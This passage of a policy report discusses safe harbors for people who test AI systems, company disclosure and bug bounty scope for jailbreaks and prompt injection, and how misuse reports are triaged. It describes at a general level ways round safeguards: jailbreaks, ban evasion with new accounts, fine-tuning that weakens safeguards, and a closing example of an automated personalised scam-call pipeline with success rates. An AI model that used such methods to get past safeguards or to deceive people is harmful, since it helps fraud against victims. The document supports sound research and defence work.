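The team should give the panel a finished version of its pipeline, and the panel should choose the targets and the number of attempts before starting, because the team might have picked a successful run from many failures. The panel can then publish the success rate, the conditions, and the claims it could not check. On the day it submits the work, the team can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files. The hash doesn't show whether the attack works, and nobody can practically reconstruct the files from it, but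 anyone who sees the files later can use it to confirm that the team hasn't altered them.

Cryptographers provided a partial example in November 2026. Anthropic had published four papers of results that one of its Claude models had found about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the work in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two US standards built on these methods, but expected the attack to improve. Its advice, which a bank's head of security could act on without following the mathematics, was that organisations should keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption.

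Anthropic had released the papers, and computers had checked the proofs, so the panel's main contribution was to explain what the results meant. Experts who vouch for a secret result ask for much more trust. The Record reported that in the same week US officials urged a faster switch from current encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries about it. Outsiders had no proof to examine and had to rely on the officials' judgement.

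Readers have good reason to ask who chose the experts, who paid them, and whether they were free to publish an unwelcome answer. A panel's assurance is also more useful for some defences than for others. An organisation can replace its encryption without knowing how the attack works, but an engineer building a filter against disguised toxins has to see some of the sequences that got through, so a panel's assurance can't replace managed access for that work.

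## Safe harbor for people who test AI systems

Testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime usually requires breaking the company's rules. The company can then close the tester's account, and in the United States it may be able to sue. A *legal safe harbor* is a company's promise not to sue or report people who test in good faith. A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to suspend their accounts. A company can offer one without the other, and how well either one protects testers depends on who decides what counts as good faith.

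### What a tester risks

Several companies have suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) mentions cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It withholds most details to protect the researchers, but one case is public. The artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, had what Southen and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen several times and did not refund the subscriptions. Losing an account can harm a researcher much more than losing the fee, because other projects may depend on the same account.

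Breaking the terms of service is also a breach of contract. At the end of 2023, Midjourney warned users in its terms that if their deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) adds to the risk. It makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets companies sue over the same conduct. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps a tester who types forbidden prompts into an ordinary account, but it helps less after a ban, because the company can then argue that it has withdrawn permission altogether.

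Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so a company might argue that a jailbreak bypasses such a measure.

Lawsuits of this kind against AI testers are mostly a fear so far. The nearest example in Longpre and colleagues' paper comes from the New York Times's copyright dispute with OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

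### The Justice Department's policy

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety.

The policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from suing. Longpre and colleagues also note that protection against criminal charges may have to be written into law before anyone can be sure of it.

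The larger gap comes from the word "security". A pipeline that breaks into computers easily fits that term, but it is less clear that the policy covers someone who tests whether a chatbot will produce racist abuse or fake sexual images of a real person, since neither involves a weakness in a computer system. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, told CyberScoop that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance but had not received any by January 2026.

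### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions from Section 1201. An existing exemption protects good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another exemption for studies of whether AI systems are trustworthy, including tests for bias and harmful output.

The request failed, for a reason that researchers could partly welcome. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the head of the office concluded that the law probably doesn't reach the techniques they had described:

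| Technique | Why Section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | The tester logs in with valid details, which most district courts do not treat as bypassing a login system |
| Getting round limits on the number of requests | Spacing requests out complies with the limit, and switching network addresses does not appear to defeat a real access control |
| Using jailbreak prompts | The system processes them like any other prompt, and countless ordinary prompts get through anyway |
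| Giving a model extra training that weakens its safeguards | Harmless extra training can weaken them too, so they hardly control access |

Breaking into the login system itself could still violate the law. The office also stressed that it was not endorsing the creation of new accounts after a ban.

The office's other reason for refusing was that nobody had shown that Section 1201 was what held researchers back. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study of jailbreaks because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. The office accepted this as some evidence that bans hamper research, but the team had not said that fear of copyright law stopped it from evading the bans. Longpre and colleagues had written that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions" to argue for protection against suspensions as well. The office quoted the remark as evidence that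 legal protection would not solve the problem.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office, mostly agreed with it about the techniques but supported an exemption. It thought that a jailbreak could fall under Section 1201 if the tester used it to extract the hidden instructions a company gives its model. It also gave more weight than the office did to academics who said that the law discouraged them. The office replied that the academics had been vague and had not named any abandoned project. It added that an exemption could backfire by implying that people it didn't cover were breaking the law.

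The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose Hacking Policy Council had asked for the clarification, told researchers that if they used only these techniques, they may now have grounds to call a threat under Section 1201 bogus. It warned that the decision does not protect them under the CFAA, and that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. A court could also disagree with the office, which relied on a written record and hedged its conclusions throughout with words such as "likely".

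Petitions for new exemptions in the current round were due on 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. On 28 October the office sorted the proposals into ten classes and said it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The security research exemption should therefore continue. Supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Anyone arguing for AI research will need to name a project that somebody dropped or cut back because of Section 1201, which the 2024 petitioners did not do.

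### Two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies offer both kinds of protection voluntarily. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise four things to anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure policy:

- It will not bring a claim under the copyright act for bypassing its technical measures.
- It will treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws.
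- It will waive any terms of use that forbid the research, for that purpose only.
- If somebody else sues the researcher, it will make known that the research was in good faith.

Under the technical safe harbor, an AI company would promise to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would not use possible harm to its own interests as a reason to restrict research. It would run an access programme with independent and timely review of proposals, offer a transparent appeal to people it suspends, and restore accounts it had wrongly penalised.

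In return, researchers would test only systems that the policy covers and promptly report what they find. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law. They would not disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users. If they came across someone else's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

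These protections would cover all behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, which goes well beyond traditional security flaws. Misuse demonstrations need this breadth because the tester is trying to get help that the policy prohibits.

Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company should not have sole discretion over who is acting in good faith. Otherwise, it could withdraw its promise whenever it disliked the findings, and researchers would have little protection. Researchers would instead have to be able to justify their conduct in court if necessary. For suspended accounts, the proposal relies on an independent reviewer because a lawsuit would be slow and expensive.

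An appendix sketches how this could work. Researchers register before they start, giving their affiliation, account key, goals, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When the company's monitoring flags an account, staff look for a registration and can suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, they check that the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, that the violations match the plan, and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules. A company that still has doubts can suspend the account and contact the institution. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to someone outside the company, with a decision in about 30 days.

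Companies could also let universities or nonprofits vet researchers. Each institution would give its own researchers access keys and take responsibility for any misuse traced to them. Meta and the University of Michigan have used a similar arrangement for social media data.

### The terms at seven companies

Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies' policies in early 2024:

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users some reason for blocking them | Offered an appeal |
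|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Stress tests allowed if the tester reported harmful output at once | No | No | No |

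No company offered a full legal safe harbor. OpenAI came closest, and it had added model safety research to its protections after reading a draft of the proposal. Only Inflection offered researchers both a reason and an appeal, though its reasons were general.

CyberScoop reported that by early 2026 OpenAI was running its own network of outside testers. People apply to join, OpenAI commissions the tests, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate programme for work on safety and misuse. Both programmes give testers more certainty than a general promise, but in the network OpenAI decides who tests what.

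Anthropic's disclosure policy, also described by CyberScoop, defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. Testers could do only the minimum needed to prove the vulnerability existed, and had to avoid real harm such as copying or deleting data. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing.

A rule of minimum proof works well for software, where one successful break-in is usually enough to prove a flaw, but badly for misuse demonstrations. Showing that a model helps reliably takes many runs, and a company could regard all but the first as excessive. Companies could avoid this by agreeing on a number of runs with testers in advance.

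### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026) tried to standardise these promises with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which it launched on 20 January. A company that adopts it makes several commitments:

- **Authorisation.** It recognises good-faith AI research as authorised. This matters most under the CFAA, because access with permission is not unauthorised access.
- **No legal action.** It will not take legal action over that research.
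- **Relief from the terms.** It grants a limited exemption from terms of service that would otherwise restrict the work.
- **Help against others.** It will support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

The protection applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. HackerOne says the protection covers attempts to bypass safeguards and produce unintended outputs, which its older framework for ordinary security research did not clearly include. Adopting it does not change the scope of a company's reporting programme. If the programme lists the company's website but not its chatbot, the chatbot remains out of scope, so testers have to check the list of systems as well as the badge that adopters display.

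HackerOne adds three principles for a strong safe harbor. Protection should apply from the start of the research, because if it depends on terms researchers accept when they submit a report, their earlier work is left in doubt. The company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and if the two sides disagree, they should look to established best practice. The company cannot later withdraw protection that has applied to a piece of research.

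That last rule stops a company from changing its terms after an embarrassing report, but it leaves room for a dispute about the researcher's motives. HackerOne says the safe harbor never applied where there is clear evidence of bad faith, so a company that wanted to sue could leave the promise in place and argue that the researcher had never qualified for it. HackerOne's explanation doesn't mention an arbitrator who would settle such a dispute.

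The announcement also doesn't include a commitment to keep researchers' accounts open. Relief from the terms of service might make a ban harder to justify, but researchers who are banned anyway need a way to get their accounts reopened, and HackerOne's summary doesn't include one.

Companies have to opt in to the AI framework, whereas new programmes get the older one by default. Once a company has opted in, it can turn the framework off only through HackerOne, which gives researchers some assurance that it will stay in place during a project. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but a customer has not necessarily adopted the framework.

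Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The promise accompanies a commitment to give selected evaluators access, so it may not protect someone who tests uninvited from an ordinary account.

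### Testing the case for safe harbor

The argument for safe harbor has four premises: outsiders find important flaws, fear of bans and lawsuits stops some of them from looking, a promise not to ban or sue them would reduce that fear, and the promise would not help criminals much.

There is good evidence that outsiders find important flaws. Longpre and colleagues list many that independent researchers found in released models. Some researchers showed that safeguards could fail in languages with little training data, and others that customers could weaken a model's safeguards through the company's retraining service. The companies might eventually have found these problems themselves, but they would not have been obliged to tell anyone.

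The same studies make it harder to show that fear deters researchers, since researchers carried them out without a full safe harbor. The Copyright Office made this point when it listed published jailbreak studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard that had apparently met no resistance. Longpre and colleagues' evidence of deterrence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. They report that researchers pick milder topics, test text instead of images, and share sensitive findings only with friends. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were deterred altogether. Those people are the hardest to find, so the evidence would likely be weak even if the problem were serious.

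There is better evidence that bans hinder research than that lawsuits do. Southen lost several accounts and the team that studied Ernie had to cut back its work, but nobody in the Copyright Office's proceeding could name a project that Section 1201 had stopped. A technical safe harbor would therefore probably help researchers more, although companies find a legal one easier to offer.

It is uncertain how much a safe harbor promise would reassure people who test AI systems, because nobody has compared the amount of research before and after a company adopted one. A short, clear promise should help a cautious university lawyer approve a project, but it would do less for a tester who expects the company to dispute their good faith.

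Whether safe harbor would help criminals depends on which kind a company offers. Someone running a fraud is hiding from the police and has little interest in a company's promise not to sue honest researchers. If caught, they could not meet the conditions, because a court would look at what they had done. But a criminal would value a promise not to suspend their account, even if it lasted only until somebody examined the account.

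A legal safe harbor therefore needs little evidence to justify. Companies rarely sue testers anyway, so they give up almost nothing by promising not to, and the promise may encourage some useful work. A technical safe harbor could do more good and also more harm, so its design matters much more.

### Impostors, third parties and intent

Critics of technical safe harbor worry that criminals will claim to be researchers, and they certainly will if a claim is enough to get protection. Suppose 200 genuine researchers and 100 criminals ask a company for protected accounts. If the company accepts everyone, a third of the protected accounts belong to criminals. If it vets applicants and approves 90% of the researchers and 5% of the criminals, it protects 180 researchers and 5 criminals, so criminals hold less than 3% of the accounts. Vetting also turns away 20 genuine researchers, so the company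 needs a way for them to appeal.

A safe harbor that mistakenly protects five criminals may be acceptable for spam, but even one could be too many for pathogens. If researchers register by topic, a company can protect a researcher's phishing tests without protecting questions about pathogens from the same account. The company can also keep its filters running, because a technical safe harbor protects the account from suspension but does not require the model to answer.

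Another objection is that a company can't authorise harm to other people. This is correct, and it limits every safe harbor. OpenAI could have promised not to sue the Zurich team over the hidden accounts on Reddit, but it could not have consented on behalf of the forum's members. Permission to make a model write ransomware doesn't include permission to run it on a hospital's computers. A company also can't make illegal content legal. Longpre and colleagues point out that in some places merely generating certain images can be a crime, whatever the reason, and they ask governments to provide guidance and safe harbors for that kind of testing.

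Legislators could close some of these gaps. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress create a safe harbor for research on generative AI platforms, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* calls one a top priority for policymakers. A law would also cover companies that refuse to offer a safe harbor voluntarily.

Companies can also object that their filters can't detect intent, since a researcher and a criminal may type the same words. This is a good reason to let automated systems block a suspicious request or pause an account, but not to make the pause permanent without review. A human reviewer can check things that a filter can't, such as a registration, an employer or a history of valid reports.

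### Hard cases

A biologist who studies how viruses spread may need to ask about traits that would also interest a weapons maker. Registration would show the company that the questions fit a real project, so it would have no reason to ban the biologist. It might still refuse to give the most dangerous answers, since anyone who stole the biologist's password could get them too. It would probably be fairest to keep the biologist's ordinary account open and provide the sensitive capability separately to people the company has vetted. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about security research policy, reported in September that Google had done something similar in computer security by limiting its Gemini Cyber model to vetted defenders.

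Longpre and colleagues use the bans on Southen, a co-author of the paper, to show why researchers need protection. Yet their sketch of a technical safe harbor involves checking whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised academic or research institution, which a freelance artist or journalist would struggle to show. This requirement makes vetting easier, but it excludes some of the people most likely to embarrass a company. Companies could also accept people who have sent in valid reports before, or who are vouched for by a newspaper or nonprofit.

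After being banned, Southen opened new accounts to finish the project. The Copyright Office thinks this doesn't violate Section 1201, but it probably breaks the terms of service, and whether it violates the CFAA is a harder question once a company has clearly told someone to stay away. It also makes a researcher look like a criminal, since criminals do the same. If the company offers a prompt and independent appeal, the tester should use it. If the company gives neither a reason nor an appeal, evading the ban is weak evidence of bad faith.

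HackerOne gives extortion as its example of bad faith. Threatening to publish a flaw unless the company pays is extortion, even if the flaw is real. Testers may still accept a reward that the company advertises, or tell the company that they will publish their findings on an agreed date. A company that treats every publication date as a threat would defeat the purpose of a safe harbor, so it should state in its policy that publication deadlines are acceptable.

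### Testing under contract

Some testers avoid most of these problems by working under an agreement with the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

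The arrangements differ in who can take part and in how much control the company keeps over publication:

| Arrangement | Who can test | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Anyone who follows the rules, with registration for account protection | A delay, usually of 90 days |
| EU code | Evaluators who meet the company's published criteria | A delay of up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
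| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Narrow redactions but no veto |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Those Anthropic selects | More than it has over METR |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four organisations | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

People with access inside a company can examine its unreleased models, and they don't have to worry that a filter will close their account during a test. METR's terms also give it strong independence, because the company can't veto a report to suppress an unwelcome result. Redaction gives a company less control than a veto, but it can still hide important information if the company alone decides what is confidential. An assessor can reduce that risk by stating in the published report how much material the company removed and what kind.

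The main weakness is that the company chooses its testers and can withdraw their access. *Policy Pulse* reported in early September that Anthropic had paused external safety testing, weeks before it announced wider access for METR. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers with connections at a company get access more easily, and METR now appears on both companies' lists. METR may well have earned that through good work, but a handful of organisations can't cover every language, profession and kind of crime. They also depend on the companies for continued access, which gives them a reason to be tactful.

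An uninvited tester has no such reason, and tests the product that the public uses. Midjourney would probably not have offered Southen a contract. Contracts therefore suit tests of dangerous capabilities and unreleased models, which few people should have access to anyway, but everyone who tests from an ordinary account still needs safe harbor.

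## How companies receive and sort misuse reports

Many companies publish a disclosure policy, which explains what outsiders may report and how. Some also run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Staff then *triage* the reports, which means sorting them by validity, severity and who must act. Companies designed most of these arrangements for software bugs, so a misuse demonstration can easily fall outside all of them.

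### Disclosure policies at 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh drew the 264 companies in their study from lists of AI products kept by the research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 documents, some of them just an email address, and checked them for 15 elements such as scope, rewards and legal protection. For the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws, they also traced how the policies had changed since 2018.

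The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36% of the sample. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% took reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. Among companies that make their own models, only 8% lacked a channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of the whole sample.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

| Profile | Companies | Approach to AI flaws |
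|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | They explain which AI flaws they accept, or give a separate address for them |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | They take reports of flaws but do not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | They have no channel (96 companies) or refuse reports about AI (7) |

A company may fix an AI flaw even if its policy doesn't cover such flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code, though its policy never mentioned AI flaws. But a researcher can't know in advance whether another company with such a policy will do the same.

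The low acceptance rates for jailbreaks and harmful output rest on small counts. Jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned them. If two more of those companies had accepted them, the share would have risen from 27% to 45%. Harmful output was in scope in 10 of 22 mentions, and improper access to data was in scope in all nine. Companies seem more willing to accept reports of conventional security breaches than reports about what a model writes.

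Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included some form of safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of the rest. Such a clause may not cover a misuse demonstration, however. Anthropic's current clause protects research done "in accordance with this Policy", but the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether the clause protects someone who tests for them.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The real mismatch may be smaller, because the incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, which includes shocking output more often than quietly repaired bugs.

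The data end in August 2025, and three of the largest model companies have changed their programmes since. Google moved AI reports into a dedicated programme in October 2025. OpenAI had been one of eight companies that discussed AI flaws but sent reports of them to a separate channel that offered no reward. It opened a bounty for safety problems in March 2026. In May, Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme and directed researchers to its bug bounty. All three still exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public programmes.

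### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept

OpenAI (2026) created its Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security flaws. It accepts reports of:

- agents, which are products that act on a user's behalf, when an attacker hijacks one by prompt injection or when one does something harmful itself;
- output or flaws that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information;
- ways round its account controls, such as evading a ban or the checks against automated use.

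OpenAI requires a hijacking to work at least half the time to qualify. It sets no such threshold for the other categories, and the same threshold would be a poor test for misuse in general, since fraudsters can make up for failures with more attempts.

Jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI, as are ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they open "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

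Whether a misuse pipeline qualifies therefore depends on how the researcher built it. One that runs inside an OpenAI agent could count as a harmful action if the report shows plausible and material harm. One that keeps working by evading bans could count under account controls. If the researcher's own program sends requests to the model from an ordinary account, the report can probably qualify only under the case-by-case clause. Even that clause may not apply if read literally, because scam victims are usually not users of the product.

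OpenAI also runs private campaigns on particular harms. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* asked vetted testers for a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI later doubled the reward to $50,000, and from 27 July 2026 it accepted only attacks on GPT-5.6.

Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. Its bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts. Anthropic asks people to email reports of these to a separate address, with enough detail to replicate the problem. It promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but doesn't make clear whether this covers reports sent to the separate address. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that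 gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of the latest model and its filters.

Google announced its AI bug bounty programme in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Google sends complaints about content to the feedback button inside each product, because the button records details such as the model version and the user's context. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google does not think a reward programme suits such issues. The button works well for reporting one bad answer but poorly for reporting a pipeline, which may spread a single fraud over hundreds of sessions and several companies' products.

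| Company | Where ordinary jailbreaks go | Work on jailbreaks by selected people | Rules on publishing that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Out of scope, with case-by-case exceptions for some flaws | Biology, $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | A non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic | A separate email address | Biology, up to $35,000 | Testers need consent, even after a fix |
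| Google | The feedback button | Grants, planned in 2024 | None announced with the grants |

The best-paid routes for reporting jailbreaks therefore give the public the least information. Secrecy makes sense for the biological questions and for attacks that still work. It is harder to justify for a jailbreak that the company has already fixed, especially if other companies' models might share the weakness. Google is more open in its main reward programmes. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence", and Google asks for reasonable notice before publication.

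The private programmes also leave out most crimes. Someone with a universal jailbreak for biology can apply to either OpenAI or Anthropic, but someone with a working pipeline for fraud or propaganda has no obvious equivalent. Rewards for other findings can be much higher, so a researcher who needs the income has good reason to look for something other than misuse. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had raised its maximum reward for exceptional critical findings.

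Outside programmes fill part of the gap. Mozilla's 0DIN accepts jailbreaks of models from several companies, including Anthropic, but for many of them it rejects jailbreaks that only produce advice on illegal drugs.

### Testing the reasons for exclusion

Piao and colleagues found that companies' most common reasons for excluding AI flaws were a lack of demonstrable impact (eight companies) and the view that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five companies said the flaws could not be reproduced consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said there was nothing they could patch.

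Brown and Jaycox say that jailbreaks typically affect the session of the person who typed them, which makes it hard to assess the harm to users. That is a fair description of someone getting a chatbot to swear, but the output of a misuse pipeline leaves the session and reaches a victim who may never have used the product. A good demonstration also supplies the evidence of harm that Brown and Jaycox say is hard to get. Companies can use their argument to reject screenshots of rude answers, but not reports of pipelines that harm other people.

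**Model safety issues have no single fix.** OpenAI told researchers in an older policy, quoted by Piao and colleagues, that model safety issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Brown and Jaycox say that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and that Google can't easily tell which ones are duplicates, although it pays only the first person to report a flaw.

These are good reasons not to pay a fixed price for every jailbreak, since the supply might never run out. But companies should still read the reports, because they can learn which topics their filters miss, even if they can't block every way around them. Anthropic has also shown that the practical problems are manageable when the target is narrow. It pays only for new, universal jailbreaks on one subject and grades the answers for detail and accuracy.

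A pipeline is often easier to interrupt than a jailbreak because it has more parts, including accounts, a certain volume of requests, and usually a connection to email or the telephone. The company may be able to limit one of these even when it can't get the model to detect the crime. OpenAI's condition of "discrete remediation steps" is therefore easier to meet than it looks, provided the reporter doesn't have to identify the steps alone, since an outsider rarely knows what the company can see or control.

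**Misuse is inherent in the product.** This wording comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until the new programme replaced that part. Google uses it to explain why abuse needs a different kind of remedy, though Piao and colleagues cite it as a reason companies give for excluding harmful content. Google writes that it often shouldn't disable a feature that people can abuse, but should add protections against large-scale abuse. For example, a spammer could use an app that lets people look up their contacts to build a database of users, so the app needs a quota on lookups.

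Most misuse pipelines rely on capabilities that also have legitimate uses. For example, a model that can hold a pleasant phone conversation for a dentist can also hold one for a fraudster. This is a reason to use a quota, an identity check or closer monitoring, but the company has to accept the report before it can take any of these measures.

The same rules contained a more useful exclusion, for harmful acts that are "already possible with other tools". This is a rough test of model uplift, and OpenAI's exclusion of easily searchable information resembles it. It works for a single answer that anyone could look up, but it is too strict for a pipeline. Fraudsters could make scam calls long before language models existed, so someone applying the test strictly would reject every report of automated scam calls, even if automation cut their cost to a tenth. Triage staff should ask whether the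 crime was possible before, and then how much easier the model makes it.

### What the forms ask

A report that reaches the right company may still lack information the staff need. In their FLARE-AI paper, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run or proposed by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. The shortest form, OpenAI's on the Bugcrowd platform, had 7 fields, and the longest, from the research organisation MITRE, had 53.

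| Feature | Systems out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Provides a route to publication | 9 |
| Shares reports or coordinates with other organisations | 8 |
| Allows anonymous reports | 3 |
| Asks whether the flaw is already public | 2 |
| Gives guidance on sexual images of children | 1 |

The organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is public to decide which reports are urgent, but only Google and the CERT Coordination Center ask this on their forms. A company that doesn't ask may put a report in the ordinary queue while attackers are already reading about the technique on social media.

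Developers also wanted to know the model's exact version, how the reporter had accessed it, and the location, which determines which laws apply. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, and the safeguards may differ between these. Most forms record only the model's name or leave the rest to a free text box.

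Someone who broke the terms of use to build a demonstration may not want to put their name on the report. But triage staff often have questions, and a company can't easily tell an anonymous researcher's test traffic from a criminal's. Anthropic asks bounty participants to label their traffic with their HackerOne username, which solves the traffic problem for people willing to be identified. An email address that doesn't reveal the reporter's name would at least let staff ask questions.

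Longer forms produce better reports but discourage people from sending them. Shorter forms let in more junk, which AI tools have made easy to write. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, October 2026) describes Google's freeze of its open-source bug bounty programme and companies' complaints about a flood of poorly researched AI-written reports. About one in six of the AI reports that Google received in its first year led a product team to make changes, so staff read about six to find one useful report. If the number of useless reports quadrupled, they would have to read about 21.

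Anthropic's bug bounty requires a working proof of concept with each report, and the company may close reports that are theoretical or that were written by AI and not validated. This is sensible for software, where the proof is usually a small program. For misuse, the same rule could push researchers to finish a dangerous pipeline just to get a reply. Triage staff should accept a demonstration of the part that involves their company's model, with an explanation of how the rest would work.

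### Sending one report to several companies

A pipeline can often run on several companies' models. Anthropic's older policy told researchers to send a separate report to each affected organisation, and the current one says they are free to do so. With 12 systems asking different questions, that can mean days of work. FLARE-AI aims to replace the separate forms with one:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves sexual images of children. If it does, the form stops and gives guidance on where to report them, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
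2. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, though a detailed report can use up to 30.
3. The reporter names the affected models, and the form shows the relevant usage policies and suggests who should be told.
4. The software turns the answers into a structured file that other computers can read, and can convert it into the formats that different recipients use.
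5. The reporter chooses from dozens of companies, agencies and databases. The software then sends the report through their systems or official email addresses. Reporters who prefer to send it themselves can download the file.

Because the report is a structured file, a company that calls something a "harm" and an agency that calls it an "impact" can each take the fields they need without asking the reporter to start again. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way.

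A shared form makes reports easier to send, but it also makes it easier to send sensitive details to too many people. For a dangerous pipeline, the reporter could send a summary to every company and give the working details only to those that confirm they are affected. Even with a shared form, a company whose policy excludes misuse may not act on the report.

### A worked example: personalised scam calls

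Suppose a company sells a hosted model that can talk on the phone. A fraud researcher reports a pipeline that reads a person's public posts, invents a reason to call them, and conducts the call. The researcher recruited 80 volunteers who agreed to receive test calls over the following month. The pipeline called half of them, and a person using a standard script called the rest. Both tried to get a made-up security code, and the pipeline succeeded with 14 of 40 people and the human caller with 10 of 40. The researcher didn't need a jailbreak, because each request looked like ordinary customer service. The researcher plans to present the work in 60 days.

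The first risk is misclassifying the report. A clerk who labels it "harmful output" might send it to a mailbox for bad answers, and a security engineer might close it because nobody broke into anything. It belongs with the team that handles fraud on the platform.

**Can the company reproduce it?** The researcher says the model completed 46 of 50 trial calls without refusing. The staff repeat the test with invented people, while colleagues play the victims, and the model completes 17 of 20 calls. By the method used earlier for repeated trials, its true completion rate is at least about 66%. The staff have confirmed that the model will make the calls, but not that it fools people, which they can't ethically test by calling strangers.

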